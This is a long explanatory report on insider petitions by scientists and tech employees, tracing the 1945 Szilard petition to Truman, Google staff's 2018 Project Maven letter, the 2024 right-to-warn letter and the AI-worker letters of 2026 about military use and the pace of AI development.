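# Insider petitions by scientists and employees in weapons and AI programs

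## What is an insider petition, and which are the main examples?

An insider petition is a joint written request or warning whose signers work, or worked, inside the program it concerns. People who build a dangerous technology have written such petitions when they came to think that someone was about to misuse it or develop it too fast. A petition needs more than one signer, so an engineer's private memo to a manager does not count. It also needs a text that states what the signers agreed on, and an addressee whom they ask to act, such as a president, an employer, a group of companies or a government.

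Scientists on the Manhattan Project wrote the best-known early insider petition in 1945. Google employees wrote one about a military contract in 2018, and in 2024 a small group of current and former staff of artificial intelligence (AI) companies asked for the freedom to warn the public. In 2026 technology workers signed at least six more petitions.

### The Szilard petition, 1945

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, motivated by fear of Germany. Szilard (1945) and his co-signers recalled in *A Petition to the President of the United States* that they had worried until recently that an enemy might attack the country with atomic bombs, and that the only defence might be to counterattack with the same weapons. The Army kept the work secret, even from the American public, so that no enemy could learn what was possible or how far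 the Americans had got. A scientist with doubts could lawfully raise them only with people who already knew about the project.

The petition began at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab, one of the project's research sites. On 17 July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues asked President Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had first published the surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. If Japan refused, they wanted him to make the decision himself, considering the moral responsibilities involved, but they did not ask him to renounce the weapon. The petition never reached him. All 70 signed by name, and they ranged from an assistant director and the physicist Eugene Wigner to junior chemists, research assistants, a technician and a "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations.

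### The Google letter on Project Maven, 2018

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017, according to The Washington Times (2018). The project used machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from many examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, to analyze video from military drones. Google supplied AI that detected and identified objects in the footage so that human analysts could work on other tasks.

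People disagreed about whether this counted as work on weapons. Global News reported that Google said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". Castelino (2018) wrote in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that the technology could help lead to drone strikes carried out without a human decision.

The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in Project Maven in March 2018, and a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began to circulate inside the company. By early April it had more than 3,100 signatures, according to The New York Times, which published the text; Castelino put the number at about 4,000. The signers asked Google to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Google decided not to renew the contract but kept the option of other work with armed forces.

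### The right-to-warn letter, 2024

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind) and Meta employ most of the people who signed the AI letters of 2024 and 2026. These companies keep much of what they know about their systems private. The 2024 signers complained that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with the public.

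Two ordinary parts of employment contracts can also combine to keep people quiet after they leave a company. Equity is pay in the form of company shares or share-like units, which an employee earns over time; vested equity is the part already earned. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to criticise the company. If the company can cancel former employees' vested equity, or stop them from selling it, it can still penalise them for criticism when it can no longer fire them.

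On 4 June 2024 Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It had thirteen signers, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They addressed no single employer but "advanced AI companies" in general, and asked them to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no interference with vested pay as a punishment for such criticism;
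- a channel, anonymous in a way that can be verified, through which current and former staff can take concerns about risks to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- a culture in which staff may raise such concerns openly, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

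The 2024 signers wanted to be free to object at all, whereas the signers of 1945 and 2018 had objected to a particular use of their work. Whether staff had that freedom was still unsettled at OpenAI in October 2026, when three safety researchers it had just dismissed asked the company to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside it.

### The letters of 2026

The first letters of 2026 again concerned military work. In February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models to surveil Americans or run autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", and urged their own leaders to refuse the same uses. The organisers verified signatures but let people withhold their names, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Roughly half of the first 450 signers gave their names,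 Engadget reported in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, and by March Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 signers. More than 100 of Google's AI staff sent a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder. In late April about 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO* (2026). A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) in May that the number had reached about a thousand.

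*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, is a short statement about AI systems that take over the work of designing their successors. The signers feared that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools with which the world could deliberately set the pace. They did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, though some headlines blurred this, such as ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the statement.

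Two more letters followed in the autumn. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. According to Mint's *Microsoft buyouts*, a group of current and former Microsoft employees wrote to management opposing what they called a "speed-at-all-costs" approach to AI. Their complaint was as much about workloads and job security as about danger, so the letter is a borderline case of an insider petition.

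### Four letters side by side

The number of signatures on an open letter depends on the day of the count. The fullest breakdown for *Pacing the Frontier* comes from akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who copied the list on the day of publication. Willison (2026) gave a higher figure five days later in *Open letters about AI development*.

| Letter | Signers | Named or unnamed | Employed or departed | Addressee | Public when sent? |
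|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, 17 July 1945 | 70 | All named | All on the project | President of the United States | No; the whole program was secret |
| Google letter on Project Maven, spring 2018 | More than 3,100 in early April; about 4,000 by a later account | Press reports gave a count without names | Employed | Google's chief executive | No; it circulated inside Google until the press printed it |
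| Right-to-warn letter, 4 June 2024 | 13 | 7 named, 6 anonymous | 5 employed, 8 departed | Advanced AI companies | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day; 1,324 by 2 August | 867 named, 267 anonymous on the first day | Employed at AI companies, a few of them no longer at the company where they made their name | US government | Yes |

Six of the eight former employees who signed the 2024 letter gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda signed again in July 2026, alongside several of the AI industry's most senior executives.

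### How it differs from whistleblowing, outside letters and resignation

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation from the inside, usually alone and often with evidence. If a leaked document is genuine, it matters less who leaked it. A petition seldom comes with documents, so readers must judge it by how many people signed, who they are and what they claim. Whistleblowers and petitioners also face different risks. A lone whistleblower is easy to trace, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, because companies check how often each employee opened a leaked file and remember who complained internally beforehand. Hilton and colleagues noted that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal acts, while no law yet covers many of the dangers that worried them.

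The two can be hard to tell apart. When OpenAI dismissed its three researchers, Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if the company was firing whistleblowers, while a spokesperson said the three had mishandled sensitive information, Common Dreams reported. The three say that neither description fits. They say they leaked nothing to the press and that their dealings with outside safety organisations were part of their jobs. Whatever the truth about the dismissals, the letter they then wrote together is an insider petition, because it is a joint text by former staff that names an addressee and lists requests.

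Insiders can also speak through anonymous interviews. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, summarised an Axios report of 24 November that drew on more than two dozen such interviews. Its sources described colleagues who thought that the companies' internal systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. The sources were warning from inside the companies, but they did not agree on a common text or make a joint request, and readers must trust the reporters about who they were.

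An open letter by outside experts may ask for exactly what insiders ask for. In 2018 more than 1,000 academics signed a petition supporting the Google employees, and Asaro published a statement by scholars who backed them. Many such letters concern AI. In October 2025, for example, a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists this statement and several others. Outsiders may know the science as well as anyone, but they have not seen the program from within and its managers cannot sack them. The 2024 signers marked this difference by listing three eminent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, under a separate heading as endorsers.

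A petition counts as an insider petition if insiders sign it, even if outsiders organise it. No employee of Google or OpenAI started "We Will Not Be Divided", according to Engadget. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, arranged the July statement, as Notebookcheck reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

Someone who resigns in protest gives up their job and further access to the program, while a petitioner keeps both but risks losing them. Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven; thousands signed the petition. A person can also sign first and resign later. Jacob Coxon is on the July 2026 list as an Anthropic employee; he left in September and accused both Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, in *«Καμπανάκι»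 από πρώην ερευνητές της OpenAI*.

### Standing, anonymity and retaliation

In this report, "insider standing" means what a signer's place in the program adds to a warning: private information, technical knowledge and something to lose. Signers of the same letter can have very different amounts of it. The July 2026 list includes the person who leads Anthropic's stress tests of whether its models behave as intended, and also one of the company's recruiters. Judging how much more an outsider should believe a claim because such people signed it is harder than headlines about "insiders" suggest.

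Anonymity complicates the question, because readers cannot judge an unnamed signer's knowledge or motives. Organisers can confirm that the signer belongs to the program, an arrangement known as verified anonymity, but this does not show what the signer knows or why they signed. However, some people might not sign if they had to give their names.

Their usual reason is retaliation, a penalty that an employer or government imposes on someone for speaking or signing, such as dismissal, loss of a security clearance or a threat to vested equity. The threat of retaliation may silence the people who know most, but it may also give more weight to the signatures that appear despite it. Which effect is stronger probably varies from letter to letter.

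## Why did the 1945 Szilard petition never reach President Truman?

Szilard's petition never reached the president because the Army was responsible for delivering it. Szilard gave it to his superior in Chicago on 19 July 1945. It arrived at the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on 1 August, and an assistant put it in a secret file. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Historians disagree about whether the petition would have changed anything if Truman had read it.

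### Two earlier attempts

Szilard had reached a president before, by drafting the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic research. In the spring of 1945 he tried to reach Truman in the same informal way. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he presented his arguments in a memorandum to James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to name Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to share it with the president.

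Some of the Met Lab scientists, including Szilard, then tried a formal report, written by a panel headed by the physicist James Franck. The Franck Report proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb so that the Japanese would know what refusing to surrender would bring.

The Franck Report was finished on 11 June, which was probably too late. Stimson had already set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials who advised him on the bomb. On 31 May it had met its Scientific Panel, made up of the physicists Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. The committee's secretary, Gordon Arneson, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the general consensus favoured direct military use with as much shock as possible. The idea of a demonstration, he said, "got shot down pretty fast". The panel told the committee that their fellow scientists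 disagreed, but they themselves saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

The fullest account of what followed is *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* by Howard Gest, one of the signers. Gest was a young chemist at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and decades later he searched the files at the National Archives to find out what had become of the petition. By his account, Szilard guessed that a test was near when the Army suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Szilard recalled that he no longer thought he could talk the government out of bombing Japanese cities, but he wanted the scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds.

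### The first draft and the covering letter

Szilard dated the first version of his petition 3 July. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and predicted that nations would find it hard to resist using them that way once anyone had begun. He also wrote that American planes were already attacking Japanese cities with methods that Americans had condemned a few years earlier when German planes used them on England. He ended by asking Truman, without conditions, to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed.

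On July 4, 1945, Szilard sent copies of the petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a letter asking them to collect signatures. In the letter (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he wrote that many of the scientists blamed ordinary Germans for keeping silent about their government's crimes. They rejected the Germans' excuse that protest would have achieved nothing, even though a German who protested risked prison or death. The scientists risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge, so Szilard argued that they had less excuse for silence, "however small the chance" of changing anything.

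If this argument is right, the petition was worth signing even if it was sure to fail, though someone who expects to fail has a motive to accept the argument. Szilard was less careful about the risk. On the same day, Major General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, asked Winston Churchill's scientific adviser to help him examine Szilard's security record (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence*).

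Szilard also told his colleagues that they had to speak because the public did not know the bomb existed, so only the people who had worked on it could form an opinion. Yet he left most of what only they knew out of the petition. His papers at the University of California, San Diego, include draft letters to the Secretary of War that go much further. In them he wrote that within ten years other countries might have bombs weighing less than a ton, each able to destroy ten to twenty square miles of a city, and that he knew of no defence against them. He feared that using the bomb on Japan would start an arms race with Russia, and he thought that only control over the manufacture of bombs, in America and abroad, could keep American cities safe.

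The petition included none of the forecasts about bomb weights, timing or Russia. Szilard called these "arguments of expediency" and said that a short petition was no place for them. Leaving them out was a real loss, because very few people could have given a president the forecast about Russia, while anyone who had heard that the bomb existed could have made the moral case. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, well within Szilard's ten-year forecast.

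### Why Szilard softened the request

Some colleagues objected to the wording of the first version, dated 3 July, and Szilard rewrote it to win broader support. In the body of that version, the signers left room for using the bomb if the United States first announced its terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender, but they made no exception in the closing request.

In the 17 July text, Szilard put the exception into the request. The signers now conceded that if Japan refused published terms, the United States might "in certain circumstances" be forced to use the bomb. Szilard cut the passage about American air raids and added one paragraph on the danger to American cities if rival powers acquired the bomb without controls, and another on the restraint that America's lead obliged it to show. He also added the second request, for a considered decision by the president himself.

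A variant dated 13 July gives some idea of what the doubters wanted. Its signers agreed with the petition in essence but replaced the last paragraph with three conditions for using the bomb: Japan must have had a chance to surrender on terms that allowed it to develop peacefully, it must have had convincing warnings that a new weapon would be used if it refused, and America's allies must share the responsibility. Szilard's final text includes only the offer of terms.

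The rewritten petition drew only 70 signatures in Chicago, up from 59, and lost some early supporters. A list in Szilard's papers names 21 people who signed the first version, and six of them did not sign the second: Richard Abrams, Karl Darrow, Warren Johnson, Herman Lisco, Elizabeth Painter and Raymond Zirkle. They may have been away, or may have disliked the concession.

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

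Secrecy kept the number of possible signers small. Groves let each worker know only what the job required, so many people on the project did not know they were making a bomb, and Szilard could hardly ask them to protest it.

Eugene Wigner, who had signed in Chicago, carried a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge. It spread quickly there until the military authorities stopped it because, they said, it implied the project had a usable weapon. This was a fair objection in July 1945, since the opening paragraph stated outright that atomic bombs were in the hands of the Army, and one lost copy could have given away the secret the whole project was protecting. According to the writer Peter Wyden, a colonel "bawled out" Wigner, and 88 people had already signed, but Gest found 67 signatures in the National Archives.

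In a separate text, the Oak Ridge scientists asked the president to have the bomb's power described and demonstrated, and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of fighting on, before using it "without restriction". Unlike Szilard, they did not ask him to hold it back until Japan had refused published surrender terms. They believed that their government had a special moral obligation in introducing the weapon, and they thought that their approach would make it more effective in the war. All the signers opposed surprise use, but the Oak Ridge group's position was closer to the Franck Report than to Szilard's petition, so Gest's view that all the versions had essentially the same message is not quite right.

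Some people at Oak Ridge objected to the petition and sent a counter-petition, now in Szilard's papers, to the management of Clinton Laboratories, the research site there. They wanted the bomb used immediately, even if it saved only "a handful of American lives", and saw no sense in a moral argument about something as immoral as war. They also complained that the original petition had jeopardized the project's security.

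Nobody circulated the petition at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller had a copy and meant to collect signatures. Many years later he told an interviewer that Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had talked him out of it by saying that scientists had no business meddling in that kind of political pressure. Teller said he was ashamed of giving in. Wyden wrote that Oppenheimer ruled that the petition could not circulate, but Gest found that Oppenheimer had only dissuaded Teller.

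Teller's story is also doubtful because the historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that Teller had never disagreed with Oppenheimer about the petition, in which case Oppenheimer had little persuading to do. Teller also had a motive for telling a story that made him look better than Oppenheimer. He had testified against Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's security clearance. But if Oppenheimer did use that argument, it was an odd one for him, because he had spent part of that spring advising the government on whether to drop the bomb on a city.

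### How many people signed?

The signature counts differ because people counted different sheets. The best count for the final Chicago text is still 70, including Szilard, because anyone can check the names on the copy in the National Archives. Szilard said 67 when he handed the sheets over and repeated that number in his August letters. Perhaps three people signed after he had counted. The editors of his recollections gave 68 for a copy returned to him in 1957, and the pacifist minister A. J. Muste, who wanted the petition published, wrote in 1946 that 64 scientists had signed.

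Gest counted 67 signatures on the Chicago petition and at least 67 more on the Oak Ridge text, and the repeated number has caused some of the confusion. With the 18 people who signed the 13 July variant, he reached a total of about 152.

| Version | What the signers wanted | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July, Chicago | No use of atomic bombs in the present phase of the war | 59; Szilard never submitted it |
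| 13 July variant | Use only after an offer of terms and convincing warnings, with the allies sharing responsibility | 18 |
| 17 July, Chicago | No use unless Japan had refused terms published in detail; then a decision by the president himself | 70 |
| Oak Ridge text | A description and demonstration of the bomb before unrestricted use | At least 67 |

If the Chicago figure is 70, Gest's sum is 155. Both totals would count twice anyone who signed two of the texts, and neither includes people who signed only the 3 July version. So about 150 people on the project signed a request for some kind of restraint, but only 70 of them signed what historians call the Szilard petition.

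### From Chicago to the secret file

Szilard did not want to send the petition through the Army. His colleagues pressed him to use official channels, which Groves also insisted on, and he reluctantly agreed. The papers then moved as follows:

- On 19 July Szilard gave the sheets to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the project. Compton was one of the four panel members who had already advised direct military use.
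- On 25 July Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer at Oak Ridge, sent them on to Groves. Szilard later gave 24 July as the date when they left for the president.
- On 1 August Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's office.
- Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put them in the secret file.

The petition itself was in a sealed envelope addressed to the president. Although Nichols had no sympathy with the signers, he recommended that Groves forward everything to the White House "with the proper comments", because he thought this would make it easier to keep scientists with political ideas inside proper channels. He also assured Groves that the papers as a whole supported the existing plans, but to do so he had to misreport a poll of the Chicago scientists. Groves did not follow the recommendation. The papers stayed with him for up to a week, a delay that mattered a great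 deal that month.

Sources disagree on whether Stimson had returned from Europe by 1 August. Many, including the museum's account, place him still in Europe. Gest does too, but near the end of his memoir he writes that Stimson had returned on 30 July. That date fits better with the War Department's explanation, which mentions only the president's absence.

Arneson gave that explanation in a memorandum for the files on 24 May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already fully considered and settled the question of using the bomb, and that the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to put their views to the Interim Committee through the Scientific Panel. For those reasons, he said, forwarding the petition would have served no useful purpose, particularly since the president was out of the country. He did not say who had decided to keep the papers from Truman.

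The first of these reasons is accurate but does not answer the petition, because the signers had addressed the one person who could reopen a settled question. The Scientific Panel had already heard and rejected the Chicago scientists' main proposal, so sending a protest against its advice back through the same four men would have been pointless. The president's absence was not much of an obstacle. Groves told an interviewer, Freed, that he had cabled Stimson at the Potsdam conference to ask again for permission to bomb Kyoto. He received a refusal almost immediately, and by the next day he had learned in a second cable that Truman agreed with it.

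Arneson also described the petition as "urging that the bomb not be used in the present war". Gest called this a blatant distortion, and it is closer to the draft of 3 July than to the text in the file. Szilard had weakened his request to win signatures, but Arneson's description in the official record did not reflect the change.

### Would it have mattered?

In 1960 Szilard told *U.S. News & World Report* that he had not thought the petition likely to affect the course of events, and that he would not be too surprised to learn that it had never reached the president.

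Most of the evidence suggests that Szilard was right to expect little of the petition. The historian Barton Bernstein argued that by 1945 the Manhattan Project had too much momentum for a petition to stop it, and Gest, who had signed, agreed. The order to drop the bomb went out on 25 July, the day Nichols wrote to Groves. Truman could also have replied that he had done much of what the signers wanted. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published their surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. Szilard might have answered that the terms were not public "in detail", since they left the emperor's future open and gave no warning of an atomic bomb.

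Other insiders did get their objections to Truman. The journalists Knebel and Bailey, in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, found a few cases in the project's files in 1963. O. C. Brewster, who worked on atomic production, wrote Truman a passionate letter. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, sent an official dissent in favour of warning the Japanese. Bard resigned on 1 July and then saw Truman in person. He argued that the Navy had already bottled up Japan, so an all-out invasion was unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the question of invasion carefully, and nothing changed. Few of the petitioners had anything like Bard's rank or access, so their signatures seem unlikely to have done more.

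Some people have thought the petition might have made a difference. When the National Archives exhibited a sheet of it in 1989, *The Washington Post* listed it among warnings that could have saved untold numbers of lives if presidents had followed them. Mitchell (2025), in *On July 4, 1945*, called Szilard's effort the strongest of the very few real attempts to stop the bombings. This view has some merit. Groves thought Truman had let an existing plan go ahead more than he had decided to use the bomb, but he also told Freed that a "no" from the president would have ended the plan. Truman's adviser Clark Clifford wrote that nobody had ever presented the president with a full argument for a demonstration.

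Groves held other petitions besides Szilard's, probably including the Oak Ridge text. If so, Truman could have read at least a short version of the argument for a demonstration if Groves had passed it on. But Truman told Clifford that he had considered a demonstration anyway and decided that it would not be enough to end so terrible a war. After the war he told reporters that using the bomb had been no different from "getting a bigger gun than the other fellow had".

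Delivering the petition would very probably not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. If Truman had found time to read it in early August, on his way home from Europe, he might have thought harder about what he was approving, which was the signers' second request.

The historian Gar Alperovitz has argued that the United States used the bomb mainly to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union after the war. If he is right, Szilard chose the wrong argument, because a president thinking about the Soviet Union would have been less interested in Japan's surrender terms than in the forecast of an arms race, which Szilard had left in his drafts.

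### The Army makes the petition secret again

Szilard said he wanted to put the scientists on record, which required making the petition public. He began trying to publish it within days of Hiroshima. On 11 August he told the Army's office at the Met Lab that he would no longer treat the text as classified, and invited its officers to identify any military secrets in it by half past five on 13 August. He believed he had the Manhattan District's approval. He offered to clear the text with the White House, and he would not release the signers' names. On 18 August he asked the journal *Science* whether it would print the petition.

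A week later Szilard had to telegraph the editors that he could not release the petition because Groves wanted it classified as secret again. Szilard refused to act on a telephone call and asked for a written reason. He received a three-page letter, also stamped secret, from an officer who said he could not know what was in Groves's mind. The officer assumed readers might conclude from the petition that there had been dissension in the project before the war ended, and that it might have slowed the work.

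This concern was very different from the one at Oak Ridge in July. By late August the whole world knew about the bomb, and the letter did not identify any technical fact in the petition that could help an enemy, so the remaining concern was the Army's reputation. Szilard made the same point in a letter to Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago. He wrote that the Manhattan District counted as secret any information that might injure the prestige of a government activity, which was far wider than the definition Congress had adopted in the Espionage Act. The Army also claimed that he would break his employment agreement with the university if he published the text, and Szilard asked Hutchins whether the university agreed. Nichols had meanwhile reminded him that the Espionage Act still applied and that the end of the war had not changed the limits on what he could disclose.

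The Army may have relaxed its position by June 1946, when Muste reported that a Major General Parks seemed to leave the decision to publish to the signers, with no opposition from the War Department. However, Gest dates the petition's declassification to September 1958. A stamp on the covering letter of 4 July cites a Defense Department directive from September 1958, but the stamp itself is dated 3 November 1961, so the archives may have released some of the related papers later.

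## Why did Google give up Project Maven in 2018 but keep its Pentagon contract in 2026?

In 2018 Google could calm its staff by letting one contract run out, and nobody threatened to punish it for that. By 2026 Google had withdrawn its written pledge against weapons work, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing the terms it wanted Google to accept. Those two changes probably explain most of the difference. Current and former employees also blame layoffs and tighter control of internal communication, which is plausible, but the evidence is mostly their own accounts.

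### What the 2018 signers asked for

Google won its share of Project Maven in September 2017 and tried to conceal the contract behind ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, according to The Intercept. When employees raised concerns internally, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees then quoted her assurance in a letter to Pichai, printed in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. They replied that she had ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications" and that the military could easily use the technology for those tasks once it had it.

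Szilard had kept what he called arguments of expediency out of his petition, but the Google signers relied on them. They told Pichai that the contract would do lasting damage to Google's brand and make it harder to hire good people, when the company was already struggling to keep the public's trust. They did not think Microsoft's and Amazon's participation reduced this risk, because Google had a history of its own and reached directly into the lives of billions of users. In a shorter moral argument, they wrote that Google could not leave responsibility for its technology to others, and that helping with military surveillance that might end in killing was unacceptable. They ended by repeating their demands that Google cancel the project immediately and renounce warfare technology.

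To support its claim that the uses were "non-offensive", Google said that the software only flagged images for people to review. The company also described the contract as a test that covered unclassified images, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). A spokesman told The New York Times that most people had signed the letter before Google had a chance to explain the project, according to the summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. This is hard to reconcile with the letter, which quotes Greene's explanation and rejects it.

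### Eight weeks of pressure

The Washington Times reported about 3,100 signatures on 4 April, and the number later rose to about 4,000. In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. Some objected to the work itself, others to the secrecy around it, and one told the site they had become less and less impressed with how management listened to people's concerns. *An open letter to tell Google* (2018) records that academics organised a letter of support addressed to Pichai, Greene and Larry Page, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The academics' letter had more than 700 signatures by 1 June and later passed 1,000.

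Greene had told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but on 31 May The Intercept (2018) published internal emails from September 2017 with much larger figures. Aileen Black, who worked on Google's sales to the Pentagon, put the whole deal at $25 to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. HotHardware's *Controversial Google Project Maven Pentagon AI Drone Defense Contract* quotes the next line of her email, in which she expected spending of $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's future revenue, but Black may have meant the Pentagon's budget for the whole program. Either way, she linked Maven to a plan for moving the Defense Department's computing to the cloud, so she saw it as a way into a larger business.

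Greene told the cloud division on 1 June that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

The letter, the resignations and the press coverage overlapped, so it is hard to say which of them led Google to give up Project Maven. The letter was not enough on its own, since Google kept defending the contract for eight weeks after the text became public. A dozen resignations could not have affected what Google was able to build, but they gave reporters a new story in May.

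The best evidence that publicity mattered is a message that Fei-Fei Li, then a senior AI scientist in the cloud division, wrote to colleagues before the leak. She said she did not know what would happen if the media began to say that Google was secretly building AI weapons, and she urged them to protect the company's "very positive images", according to Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018). But a story about software that labels objects in video would probably have faded by April if thousands of employees had not objected. The most likely explanation is that Google's managers feared bad publicity and their own employees kept it going. Greene gave a different reason, telling her division that Google had always said this was an 18-month contract.

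### What Google conceded

The signers got less than they asked for on both points. Google worked on the project for another nine months instead of cancelling it immediately. On 7 June, Pichai published AI principles instead of renouncing warfare technology. Under these principles, Google would not build weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In the same post, he wrote that Google would continue to work with governments and armed forces in other ways. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage might pass this test, since its principal purpose is not to injure anyone. Castelino noted at the time that it was unclear whether the principles could prevent another project like Maven.

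Other military work therefore stayed open, and Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI, a multibillion-dollar contract to provide cloud computing to the Pentagon. The principles did constrain Google at first. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, credits them in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) with making Google drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018, evidently JEDI. If he is right, the policy that the signers won cost Google a chance at a far larger contract than Maven.

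The signers ended Google's part in Maven, but the project continued. In March 2019 Kent Walker, a Google executive, told staff that the company's internal ethics review had approved the vendor that would take over the work, according to The Intercept (2019). Later that month The Intercept (2019) linked the project to Anduril, a defence start-up. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, eventually took it over, and its Maven business has grown to $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

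### How the pledge disappeared

Google returned to defence work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 4 February 2025 it removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform running on Google's AI model, Gemini, to all its personnel. In March 2026 Google added AI agents, limited to unclassified work, for office tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets.

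Hassabis later told an interviewer that Google's principles had not changed. He said their core had always been that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh its risk of harm, and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights. He added that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could assume democratic values would win.

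He has a point, because the 2018 principles did include a general test of overall harm. But they also listed things that Google would not do whatever the benefits, and Hassabis helped remove that list. Turner objected that people commit to principles in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of them later. Without the list, employees could no longer object that a weapons contract broke a company rule. They could only argue that management had weighed the benefits wrongly, probably without ever seeing the contract.

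### The letters of February and March 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Under these terms, a company could not set limits of its own beyond the law. According to legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), US agencies may lawfully buy data about Americans from brokers and have an AI system analyse it, which in practice would amount to mass surveillance.

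Anthropic already had a $200 million contract that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave it until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop those limits. Otherwise he would cancel the contract and label the company a "supply chain risk", a status the government normally reserves for compromised foreign firms. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its model anyway.

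After reading of the ultimatum, Turner wrote to colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel on 26 February that Google should stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people reacted with a heart. He approached them privately because he understood that Google disapproved of organising through large internal channels. Within a day or two, he and a few friends had collected about 250 signatures on a letter to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The Decoder reported more than 100, probably from an earlier count. The letter asked Dean to do everything he could to stop any deal that allowed surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human oversight.

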